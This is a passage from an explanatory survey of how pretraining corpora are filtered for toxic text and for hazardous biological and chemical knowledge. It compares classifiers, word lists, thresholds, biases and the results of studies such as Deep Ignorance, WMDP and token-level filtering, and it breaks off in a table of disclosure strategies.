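The shift towards science matters for hazard filters because technical knowledge about pathogens or toxic chemicals often appears in research papers, theses and textbooks. Both classifiers that Wettig and colleagues studied increased the share of academic writing. If hazardous technical text scores like other scientific text, quality filtering will remove less of it than of most other material, so it will make up a larger share of the remaining data.

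The topic shares suggest roughly how large this effect could be. When Wettig and colleagues used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to keep 14.5% of their corpus, it kept about 56% of the science and technology text. Suppose a corpus of a million pages has 100 hazardous ones, and the filter keeps them at the same rate as other science pages. The filtered corpus would have 145,000 pages, of which 56 would be hazardous. The number of hazardous pages falls by almost half, but their prevalence rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,600. Developers usually train for a set number of tokens, whatever the size of the pool, so a model trained on the filtered pages would be trained on nearly four times as much hazardous text as one trained on the unfiltered pages.

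This is an inference from topic shares, not a measurement of hazardous text. "Science and technology" is a broad category that includes mathematics, and hazardous pages may score quite differently from its average page. Some dangerous instructions circulate in short, badly written forum posts, which a quality filter would probably remove. The effect also depends on the classifier, since DCLM's roughly doubled the share of science instead of quadrupling it.

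*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides weak evidence in the same direction. It used a list of biology terms to flag documents that might contain dangerous knowledge. The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a final phase with more instructional and specialised text. The difference is small, and most biology terms also appear in harmless documents. The main training text came from DCLM and had already been through a quality classifier, so the comparison can't show how common such documents were before that filtering.

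## Toxicity and adult-content classifiers

Developers who want to remove insults, hate speech or obscenity often use a toxicity classifier trained on comments that people have labelled. They do so because word lists match words regardless of context, and quality classifiers do not measure abuse.

### From labelled comments to web pages

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) explains that annotators read comments from online forums and marked profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. The model learned from these labels to score any text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). The API's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

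Longpre and colleagues tried five thresholds on a copy of C4 made without the word list, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset.

| Documents removed if they score above | Share of training data removed | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 5% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 14% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 24% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 39% | −2.7% |

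Two developers could both truthfully write that they removed toxic text with Perspective, even if one discarded 2% of the data and the other 39%.

Stating the threshold helps, but the same threshold can remove very different shares of different corpora. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents scored at least 0.5, compared with the 24% in the table. Longpre and colleagues also warn that the model behind such a service can change over time, which makes old results hard to reproduce.

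Some developers train their own classifier instead. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on 320,000 examples from two public Jigsaw datasets. The paper evaluates it by how closely its scores follow Perspective's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. This measures the classifier's agreement with Perspective, including Perspective's mistakes, but not its error rate against human judgement.

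The classifiers for Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, are simpler and easier to examine. *Dolma* (2024) describes two, both built with fastText, a program for training small, fast text classifiers. They were trained on a Jigsaw dataset in which a forum comment can carry any of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate. The positive examples for the "hate" classifier were all comments with at least one label, except those marked only as obscene. The positive examples for the "NSFW" classifier ("not safe for work", a common tag for sexual material) were the comments marked obscene.

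The NSFW classifier was trained on obscene remarks in online discussions. *Dolma* warns that it catches only toxic text on sexual or obscene topics, so an explicit story without any abuse could pass, although a reader who sees "NSFW filter" will probably think of pornography.

The Dolma team scored each sentence of its web text and removed those above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.4, the filters removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text. At 0.0004 they removed 29.1% to 34.9%, and a small test model trained on what remained generally performed better. The team still chose 0.4, because the stricter setting would have left too few tokens. The amount of toxic text left in the corpus therefore depended partly on how large the corpus had to be.

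### Identity words and dialect

Classifiers trained on comments tend to give higher toxicity scores to text that merely mentions certain groups. Suppose that 10% of the training comments are toxic, and that the word "gay" appears in 1% of the toxic comments, where people use it as an insult, but in only 0.1% of the others. Out of 100,000 comments, 100 toxic and 90 harmless ones would contain the word. A classifier that used only this word would give each of them a 53% chance of being toxic. That is far too high for a website where people use the word to describe themselves. Other words on the page can lower the score, but they have to offset the effect of this one.

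Classifiers can also wrongly flag text because of its dialect. If annotators mistake ordinary expressions in African American English for rudeness, a classifier trained on their labels learns to repeat the mistake. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite 2019 research that found hate-speech classifiers were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive.

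The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) credits two 2021 studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, with finding that detoxifying a training set marginalises minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. These studies give developers reason to test for this bias, but they are too old to provide error rates for current classifiers.

The Dolma team ran such a test by applying its toxicity classifier to Reddit comments from forums devoted to particular places, as a rough substitute for national varieties of English. The share of comments flagged differed by less than 5 percentage points between any two places, and the team saw little or no bias. But a comparison of countries can't reveal a higher error rate for African American English within the United States. A gap of almost 5 points also isn't necessarily small, given that the filters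 removed only about 6% of the web text.

### Effects on the trained model

Longpre and colleagues also tested how toxicity filtering affects a model's behaviour. They trained each pretrained model further on labelled examples of hateful and offensive text, then measured how well it recognised such text. Models pretrained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The models that recognised it best were pretrained on data from which the researchers had removed the *least* toxic documents. This matters to anyone who wants to use a language model to moderate a website.

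Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score what the models wrote, which weakens their measurement of toxic output. If Perspective doesn't detect some kind of abuse, that abuse stays in the training data and also goes uncounted in the model's output.

Question-answering scores also fell as the filter became stricter, as the table above shows. Longpre and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had less data to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the opposite filter removed 8% of the data and raised the average score by 1.7%. Books may be part of the reason. In The Pile, they had the most profane and sexual content of any source, yet they also scored high for quality, so a filter that removes toxic documents may also remove a good deal of well-written prose. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller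 differences could be chance.

The Dolma team, in contrast, found that stricter filtering improved general performance. Its filters deleted individual sentences and kept the rest of the page, while Longpre and colleagues deleted whole documents, which may explain the difference. The two teams also used different classifiers and tests.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) goes further and argues for adding toxic text. The researchers mixed posts from 4chan, a forum with a great deal of abuse, into C4. The more 4chan text they added, the more toxic the base model became. But when they steered the models away from toxic output, those trained with 4chan text ended up less toxic than those trained without it. Their explanation is that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to correct. A developer may therefore leave toxic text in a corpus on purpose.

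### Seven filters on the same pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same text in an AAAI-26 paper that also surveys 55 developers' reports. They drew five samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl, averaging about 103,000 English documents each. A program found people's names in each sample and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin and was built mainly from Wikidata. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. They then applied each filter to the sentences or documents containing these mentions.

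Two of the filters were word lists: Shutterstock's, which C4 used, and a refined version of HateBase, a collection of hate-speech terms. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, a fastText classifier of the kind used for Dolma, and profanity-check, which The Pile's developers had used. The other two were GPT-3-style quality classifiers, one using Wikipedia as its reference set and the other using OpenWebText. In the table, "post-colonial" is the paper's term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

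| Share of mentions removed | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
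| Quality, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The two word lists removed different kinds of text. Shutterstock's most frequent matches were mainly sexual words such as "sex", "porn" and "nude", while HateBase's included "slave", "blacks" and "dykes". Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers who choose Shutterstock's list target pornography, while those who choose HateBase's target racism and misogyny. Some of the matches must be mistakes. HateBase's top five include "married to", and Shutterstock's include "dick", which is also a man's first name. Every sentence in the comparison names a person, so both entries would often match harmless biography.

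The classifiers also flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged 2,155 and fastText flagged 2,649, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText did, so the two overlapped on about a quarter of the sentences that at least one of them flagged. Perspective flagged only 459, most of them among those the other two had flagged. The researchers had set its threshold at 0.8, and a lower one would have flagged more sentences and perhaps reduced the overlap.

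The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin in nine of the ten comparisons, and equally often in the tenth, for post-colonial people under Perspective. With fastText, the rate for women was almost three times the rate for men. Part of this gap comes from the filters working as intended. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, although it was not among the most common in the unfiltered text.

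The absolute effect on the corpus is slight. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and the removal rates in the table imply a share of 21.4% after the fastText filter and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list. The OpenWebText quality filter raised the share to about 24.7%, a much larger change in the opposite direction. The study covers only people well known enough to appear in Wikidata, and the effect on text about private individuals may differ.

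Stranisci and Hardmeier also asked whether quality filters remove toxic text as a side effect. They took the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged and counted how many remained after each quality filter. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and either 90.5% or 93.5% of the flagged ones, since the published paper gives the first figure in a table and the second in the text.

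With either figure, the quality filters removed flagged sentences less often than others, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of what remained. For the OpenWebText filter, that share rose by about a quarter. Nobody checked by hand whether the flagged sentences were harmful, but the result fits what Longpre and colleagues found in C4 and The Pile, where documents with high and low quality scores differed little in toxicity, profanity or sexual content. If a developer reports only a quality filter, readers have no reason to think that toxic text is rarer in the corpus than in the crawl.

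### What remains in filtered corpora

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful pages in corpora that developers had already filtered. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o detailed instructions and had it label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The instructions separate "toxic" pages, which promote a harm, from "topical" pages, which only discuss it. For example, a guide to hiding an eating disorder would be toxic, while clinical advice on treating one would be topical.

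| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic, any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

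If 2.1% of C4 is toxic in this sense, the corpus contains about 7.7 million such documents. Almost all of the reduction from Common Crawl is in sexual content. The other four toxic categories total 2.1% in Common Crawl, 1.9% in C4 and 3.4% in FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has more shopping pages, which the filters for C4 and FineWeb tend to remove, so other material makes up a larger share of what is left. The comparison can't be used to measure any filter's recall, because the samples came from different collections of pages rather than one collection before and after filtering.

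GPT-4o's labels for toxic pages had a precision of 87% and a recall of 79% when checked against two experts' labels for 491 pages. Recall was lowest for ideological harm (57%) and for hate and violence (61%), partly because news reports of hateful incidents are hard to classify. These figures may somewhat overstate the labels' accuracy, since the researchers refined GPT-4o's instructions to improve performance on this test set.

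They also chose the 491 pages to include many harmful ones, up to a third of the set, so the precision doesn't carry over to ordinary web pages. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled just 1% of C4's harmless pages as toxic, nearly half of the 2.1% would be false alarms. With a recall of 79%, it would also have missed some toxic pages. The rates in the table are best read as rough estimates.

Running GPT-4o on an entire corpus would be very expensive, so Mendu and colleagues trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on its labels. They report a precision of 88% and a recall of 81%. But GPT-4o had also labelled the test pages, so these figures measure how well HarmFormer agrees with GPT-4o. On a public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, HarmFormer had a precision of 64% and a recall of 84%, compared with 82% and 55% for Perspective.

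Image filters have been checked against known illegal content, which is rarely possible for text filters. LAION-5B was a public dataset of about five billion links to web images with their captions, and its makers had run an adult-content classifier on it. In 2023 the researcher David Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known child sexual abuse images, and also used other methods. Hong and colleagues report that he found thousands of illegal images, some of which the classifier had not tagged. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Fingerprint matching doesn't depend on a classifier, so it can find images that a classifier missed. But it only finds copies of images that have already been catalogued, so the number found is a minimum.

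Hong and colleagues studied CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the DataComp project. Its makers had already filtered it for adult content. In a random sample of 400,000 captioned images, the researchers read the captions from websites that a commercial service had classed as adult or violent, and found 211 that were sexually explicit. At that rate, the whole collection would contain nearly 7 million such captions. This too is a minimum, because they checked only English captions from those websites and did not look at the images.

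DataComp's next filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its image, and kept the top 30% of pairs. It removed 200 of the 211 explicit captions, although it was not designed to look for them. It also removed captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" much more often than captions with other identity words. Among pictures with a single face, a face-analysis program counted 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues caution that some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, so CLIP's biases may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern resembles the one Dodge and colleagues found for C4's word list.

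### Several targets under one name

Estimates of how much of C4 is toxic differ by a factor of more than 500. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports toxic language in 0.01% of documents using a list of offensive terms, and in 5.75% using a classifier. Mendu and colleagues estimate 2.1%. The lowest figure is unsurprising, since C4's developers had already removed pages containing many of the words on the list.

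The highest figure may be partly due to the counting rule, which treated a whole document as toxic if it contained one toxic sentence. Even if C4 contained no toxic text, a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 sentences in 1,000 would label 5.8% of 20-sentence documents as toxic.

Better measurement would not remove all of the disagreement, because developers mean different things by "toxic". *Dolma* acknowledges that there is no single definition, and that annotators' beliefs and the makers' backgrounds affect what counts. Perspective's annotators looked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. For the language model Gopher, the developers used Google's SafeSearch, which mainly filters out pornography, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). Mendu and colleagues asked whether a page promotes harm, even in polite language.

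A word list would remove a news report that quotes a racist speech in full because of the slurs, and Perspective might well give it a high score, but under the instructions from Mendu and colleagues it is topical and should stay. On a friendly forum where members encourage each other to starve themselves, the posts may contain no insults or obscenities, so Perspective could score them low, while Mendu and colleagues would class them as toxic. Perspective's recall on their 491 pages was only 51%. It missed some pages that were toxic by its own standard, and others of a kind that its annotators were never asked to look for.

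A classifier trained on rude comments is unlikely to give a high score to a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen, because such protocols are usually as polite as any other scientific text. A developer who wants to keep them out of a corpus needs a filter built for that purpose.

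## Filters for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed public account of such a filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus, and published how they built the filter, how much it removed, and examples of what it removed by mistake. Every filter of this kind requires deciding which facts count as dangerous, and many facts that would help an attacker also help vaccine developers.

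### A safe substitute for dangerous knowledge

Publishing a list of the most dangerous facts in biology would help the people researchers want to stop. Studies of hazard filters therefore usually target proxy knowledge, which is close to dangerous knowledge but safe to publish. The standard source is WMDP, a public multiple-choice test. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) divided knowledge into three levels: general science, expert knowledge and weapons instructions. They wrote 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security from the middle level, choosing facts that lead up to, border on or form part of the most dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the project cost more than $200,000.

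The WMDP team also collected 24,453 scientific papers related to the biology questions and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used these as labelled examples for their filter, treating the first set as targeted and the second as harmless. In practice, the filter targeted text that resembles papers related to one set of exam questions.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

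The filter has two stages, a list of terms and a classifier. To make the list, the team used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search 15,231 of the targeted papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The same model then checked each term individually for relevance to biological risk. The team also required at least 40% of a term's occurrences in the labelled papers to be in targeted papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

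The 40% rule is lenient because a term can pass even if it occurs mostly in general biology papers. The paper prints a random sample of 100 terms, most of which are everyday vocabulary from virology, immunology and molecular biology, including names of laboratory products.

A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two, just over 90% of the total, stay in the corpus without further checks. The rest go to the second stage, unless the developer wants a strict filter and discards them all.

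The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier that the team trained further on 198,184 examples, about a third of them targeted. The labelled papers alone didn't represent the corpus, which also contains lecture transcripts, news and exam questions, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. It also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the program had found to contain enough listed terms. Although its instructions were to include borderline cases, Llama put only about 8,500 of these pages, or 11%, in the targeted class, which suggests that most web pages flagged by the list are harmless.

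The whole procedure added at most 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. Roughly half of this was used to generate synthetic examples for the classifier, and about a quarter to run the classifier over the main corpus. Searching for terms takes little computation and leaves the classifier only one document in ten to check. The run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

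### One aim, several filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on the output of several versions of this filter. They report removal rates for the main training text and for the text used in the shorter final phase.

| Version of the filter | Main training text removed | Final-phase text removed |
|---|---|---|
| List of terms alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| List, then classifier with threshold 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
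| List, then classifier with threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The list alone removes 34.5 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training text. Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 reduces that to 3.9 million, so the classifier keeps about eight of every nine documents that the list flags. A developer could describe any of these versions as a filter that removes documents with knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

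The names O'Brien and colleagues give their filters can also mislead. Their "strong filter" and "weak filter" removed exactly the same documents from the main training text, because both used the list alone there. They differ only in the final phase, when the weak filter adds the classifier and the strong filter still uses the list alone.

The threshold of 0.0105 is unusually low. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, a document stays only when its chance of being harmful is about 1% or less. The team chose this value, which removed about 5% of the final-phase text, and did little further tuning. The filter also splits long documents into pieces and discards the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold. Long documents are therefore more likely to be removed than short ones, as they were with C4's word list.

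In the weak filter's final phase, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. A reader who knew only the removal rate might therefore overestimate how much biology the model missed, because different biology partly replaced what was removed.

The choice of target matters even when a filter doesn't have to guess what a document is about. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied this with protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. Sequence databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer can filter by looking up a label. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they compare four filters, each narrower than the last:

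- all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells
- proteins from viruses that infect humans

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. In the largest model trained without any viral proteins, one family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the decline among families with enough test sequences. On a second task, predicting the effects of mutations, it was the only family for which the team could be confident of any decline. So readers can't tell which viruses the model handles badly, even from a precise statement like "we removed all viral proteins".

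### What the filter removed by mistake

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* prints two randomly chosen documents from each of six sources. The weak filter had removed all twelve from the final-phase text, so the classifier had checked them. They include a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a programmer's question about how to protect compiled .NET code from copying, and a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring.

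O'Brien and colleagues report that non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common source of mistakes. This may be partly because the language model that labelled the web pages was instructed to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID. A classifier trained on those labels could easily learn to flag text about COVID whether or not it is technical. The team suspects that the classifier misjudged translation exercises because it had learned only from English text. They don't explain why the .NET question was removed, but they say that most of the documents removed from that source, a network of question-and-answer sites, were probably removed by mistake.

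These examples are not typical, since most of the removed documents were scientific papers or web pages. The team describes the papers as mainly biomedical research, public health and virology. The two in the sample are a review of possible causes of a bowel disease and a study of blood cells from patients with a liver infection. If these two are representative, most of what the filter removes by mistake is ordinary medical research, and only a little is sport and business news. Two documents per source are far too few to estimate an error rate, particularly as the sources differ greatly in size.

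O'Brien and colleagues write that they deliberately designed both filters to err towards removing too much, because they wanted to miss as few targeted documents as possible. In a blog post about the project, they say they were surprised that the list could remove nearly a tenth of the training data with little harm to most general test scores. This persuaded them that removing too little is the more common problem. They also expect better filters to achieve the same effect while removing far less.

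The general scores partly support this. The average over four tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain came from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. That task has little to do with biology, so the gain may well be chance, and chance could also hide a small loss elsewhere.

The tests also provide little information about how much harmless knowledge a model loses in the subjects closest to the target. The team measured harmless biological knowledge with high school and college biology questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. A drop in virology scores would therefore not count as a loss of harmless knowledge, even though a virology student would probably notice the filter's mistakes sooner than anyone else. O'Brien and colleagues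 do warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

Outsiders can't easily check the removed text. The team released its models and code but, as a precaution, withheld the removed documents and redacted the criteria in its labelling instructions. This rules out an audit like the one Dodge and colleagues made of C4's word list, but publishing the removed text would gather the most sensitive part of the corpus in one place.

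### Anthropic's six scoring methods

O'Brien and colleagues, whose work first appeared in August 2025, built one kind of classifier. That same month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a comparison of several. Its report, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes six ways to score documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

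| Method | How it scores a document | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | A large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checks the document against written rules | Very high |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares how well two models predict the document, one of them trained further on harmful text | Very high |
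| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes the same comparison, but one model has harmful examples in its prompt instead of extra training | Very high |
| FastText | Adds up learned weights for words and pairs of words | Very low |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

The holdout-loss methods rely on language models being better at predicting text similar to their training data. If a model trained on harmful documents predicts a page much better than an ordinary model does, the page probably resembles those documents.

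Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the methods on, so they generated some. Claude wrote the harmless half by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote the harmful half by answering WMDP questions. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. But the prompted classifier needs a large model to read every document, which Anthropic judged too expensive for an entire pretraining corpus, so it used the small fine-tuned model.

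The team also tried to improve on this choice with two combinations. Using the list of names alongside the fine-tuned classifier to flag documents made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents with those names. The other added the prompted classifier as a second step, which limits the computation needed because the large model doesn't have to read every document.

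This second combination didn't help, even though it included the method with the highest test score. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions. The ranking on synthetic documents therefore did not predict which filter would work best on the corpus. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, and that written rules may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. They used the fine-tuned classifier alone.

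They then compared thresholds by training a separate model for each. When the filter was too aggressive, scores fell mainly in harmless chemistry and biology, while those for prose, code and general knowledge held up. This fits the errors in *Deep Ignorance*, where the text removed by mistake was typically a biomedical paper. At their chosen threshold, 0.939, they found no significant loss on any harmless test and a modest reduction in weapons knowledge.

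This threshold isn't comparable to the 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* because the two belong to different classifiers and Chen and colleagues don't report what share of documents their filter removed.

### Removing single tokens

All of these filters keep or discard whole documents, which is crude when only one paragraph is dangerous. If a 2,000-token news article contains a 50-token hazardous passage, a filter must either keep the passage or discard the other 1,950 tokens along with it.

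Experiments with Wikipedia suggest that removing a subject more thoroughly also removes knowledge of related subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology from the training text of a small model. A weak filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's classifier had labelled as biology. A strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The strict filter left the model with less knowledge of biology than the weak one did, because some of that knowledge had been in the articles on other subjects, but it also made the model worse at those subjects.

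In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford tested a finer method. They note that GPT-2, an English language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picked up some French from short French phrases in its English training documents. A model might learn other unwanted things from scattered passages in the same way.

Rathi and Radford filter tokens in two ways. With *loss masking*, an unwanted token stays in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. With *removal*, the model isn't trained to predict the token either, and a placeholder replaces it in the context. Both methods keep the rest of the document in the corpus.

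Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for meaningful tests of weapons knowledge, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the unwanted subject and biology as the related subject the model should keep.

The hard part is labelling individual tokens, because a word like "virus" may refer to an infection or to malicious software, depending on the words around it. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They identified 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".

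This procedure takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, which processes the text on both sides of each token. For comparison, they trained a document classifier in a similar way.

They first compared the two methods at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Whenever both methods damaged medical knowledge equally, the token filter did less damage to biology, even though the document classifier had the higher F1 score on its own test set (0.94 against 0.89). The scores aren't directly comparable, because one counts documents and the other counts tokens.

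The gap grew with model size. Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models. It would need about one-thirtieth of the computation used by the models with document filtering, and about one seven-thousandth of that used by the models with token removal.

Loss masking directly prevents a model from being trained to predict medical words, so prediction scores might exaggerate its effect. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the models with questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to random guessing. On free-form questions about common health topics, the models with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering reduced correct answers less. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in subjects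 further from medicine.

Other work also suggests that dangerous knowledge is unevenly spread within documents. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for tracing what a model learned back to its training text, reports an experiment in which researchers further trained the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on text mostly from the WMDP papers. They then estimated how much each token contributed to the model's biosecurity knowledge. Filtering out the tokens that contributed most raised the model's error on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

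These results mean that a document filter can fail in two ways that document counts don't measure. It may correctly keep a document that is harmless as a whole but contains a hazardous passage, or correctly remove one that consists mostly of useful text. Both would count as correct decisions in the four-cell table, so a developer could report perfect precision and recall for documents and still leave hazardous passages in the corpus.

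Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became much less effective when they randomly changed even a few labels. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also lowers the model's general performance. Their classifier identifies tokens *about* medicine, which may not be the tokens that a model learns medicine from. Medicine is also a large, familiar subject with plenty of labelled text, whereas weapons knowledge is rarer and harder to define, so the size of token filtering's advantage may differ there.

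### The dual-use problem

The deepest difficulty is that much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm, and better labels would not change that. To design a vaccine, researchers have to understand how a virus infects cells and how the immune system recognises it. Someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous would need some of the same knowledge. The WMDP questions cover one area of research that also supports gene therapy.

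A paper on such a subject isn't clearly "targeted" or "not targeted", so someone has to decide how to label it, and the filter's precision and recall depend on that decision. A developer who treats all of virology as targeted can report few mistakes while removing most of what a vaccine researcher would want. A developer with a narrower definition may produce a more useful corpus but report many more wrongly removed documents.

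In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) compared how a language model internally represents hazardous biology questions from WMDP and ordinary virology questions from a general exam. When they plotted both in two dimensions, 43% of the ordinary questions fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The plot simplifies a much richer representation, so a classifier may be able to separate the questions better than this overlap suggests. But a filter that relies on vocabulary or general subject matter would have trouble separating them.

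Li, Pan and colleagues warned in 2024 that removing dual-use knowledge from a trained model could harm defenders as much as attackers. The argument applies equally to filtering pretraining data. They proposed offering a restricted model to the public and an unrestricted one to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

Several teams have since looked for ways to make this cheaper than training two models from scratch. Rathi and Radford propose training a filtered model and later teaching a copy of it the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues note that their filtered models can still use information that someone supplies in the prompt. An attacker could exploit this, but a company could also give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers without changing the model.

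Shilov and colleagues get both versions from a single training run. Documents labelled as dangerous update only a small, reserved part of the network. The developer can later delete that part to produce the restricted version, or leave it in place for trusted users. Labelling mistakes also do less harm than they do with filtering, because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still tends to update the reserved part. In their Wikipedia experiment, the method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. The model in that experiment had only 254 million parameters, so the slowdown and the benefit could be quite different at the scale of current systems.

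Lee and colleagues go further and argue for keeping hazardous text in the training data. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences, then train the model to give hazardous answers only after the marker and to refuse without it. Users of the deployed model never receive the marker. Lee and colleagues reason that a model that has learned to recognise dangerous answers can refuse more selectively. When tested with harmless free-form questions about virology, their model refused 30%, while a model with standard refusal training refused 48%.

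Their method also leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model, so it suits only companies that keep the model on their own servers. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead designed *DETER* for models that anyone can download. They train the model on a filtered corpus and, at intervals, train it to become worse at predicting the unwanted text. In their tests, which also used medicine as the subject, this made medical knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone did.

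A developer that releases a model for download can't reserve the fuller version for approved users, because anyone who obtains a copy can pass it on. The developer can release only the filtered version, so vaccine laboratories and attackers get a model with the same gaps in its knowledge.

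## What developers and regulators publish about filters

O'Brien and colleagues and the Anthropic team published far more about their hazard filters than most developers do about any filter for harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports to find out what developers usually disclose. Most of the reports were on English language models that ranked high on public leaderboards. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted what they found into eight strategies.

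| Strategy | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Uses only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
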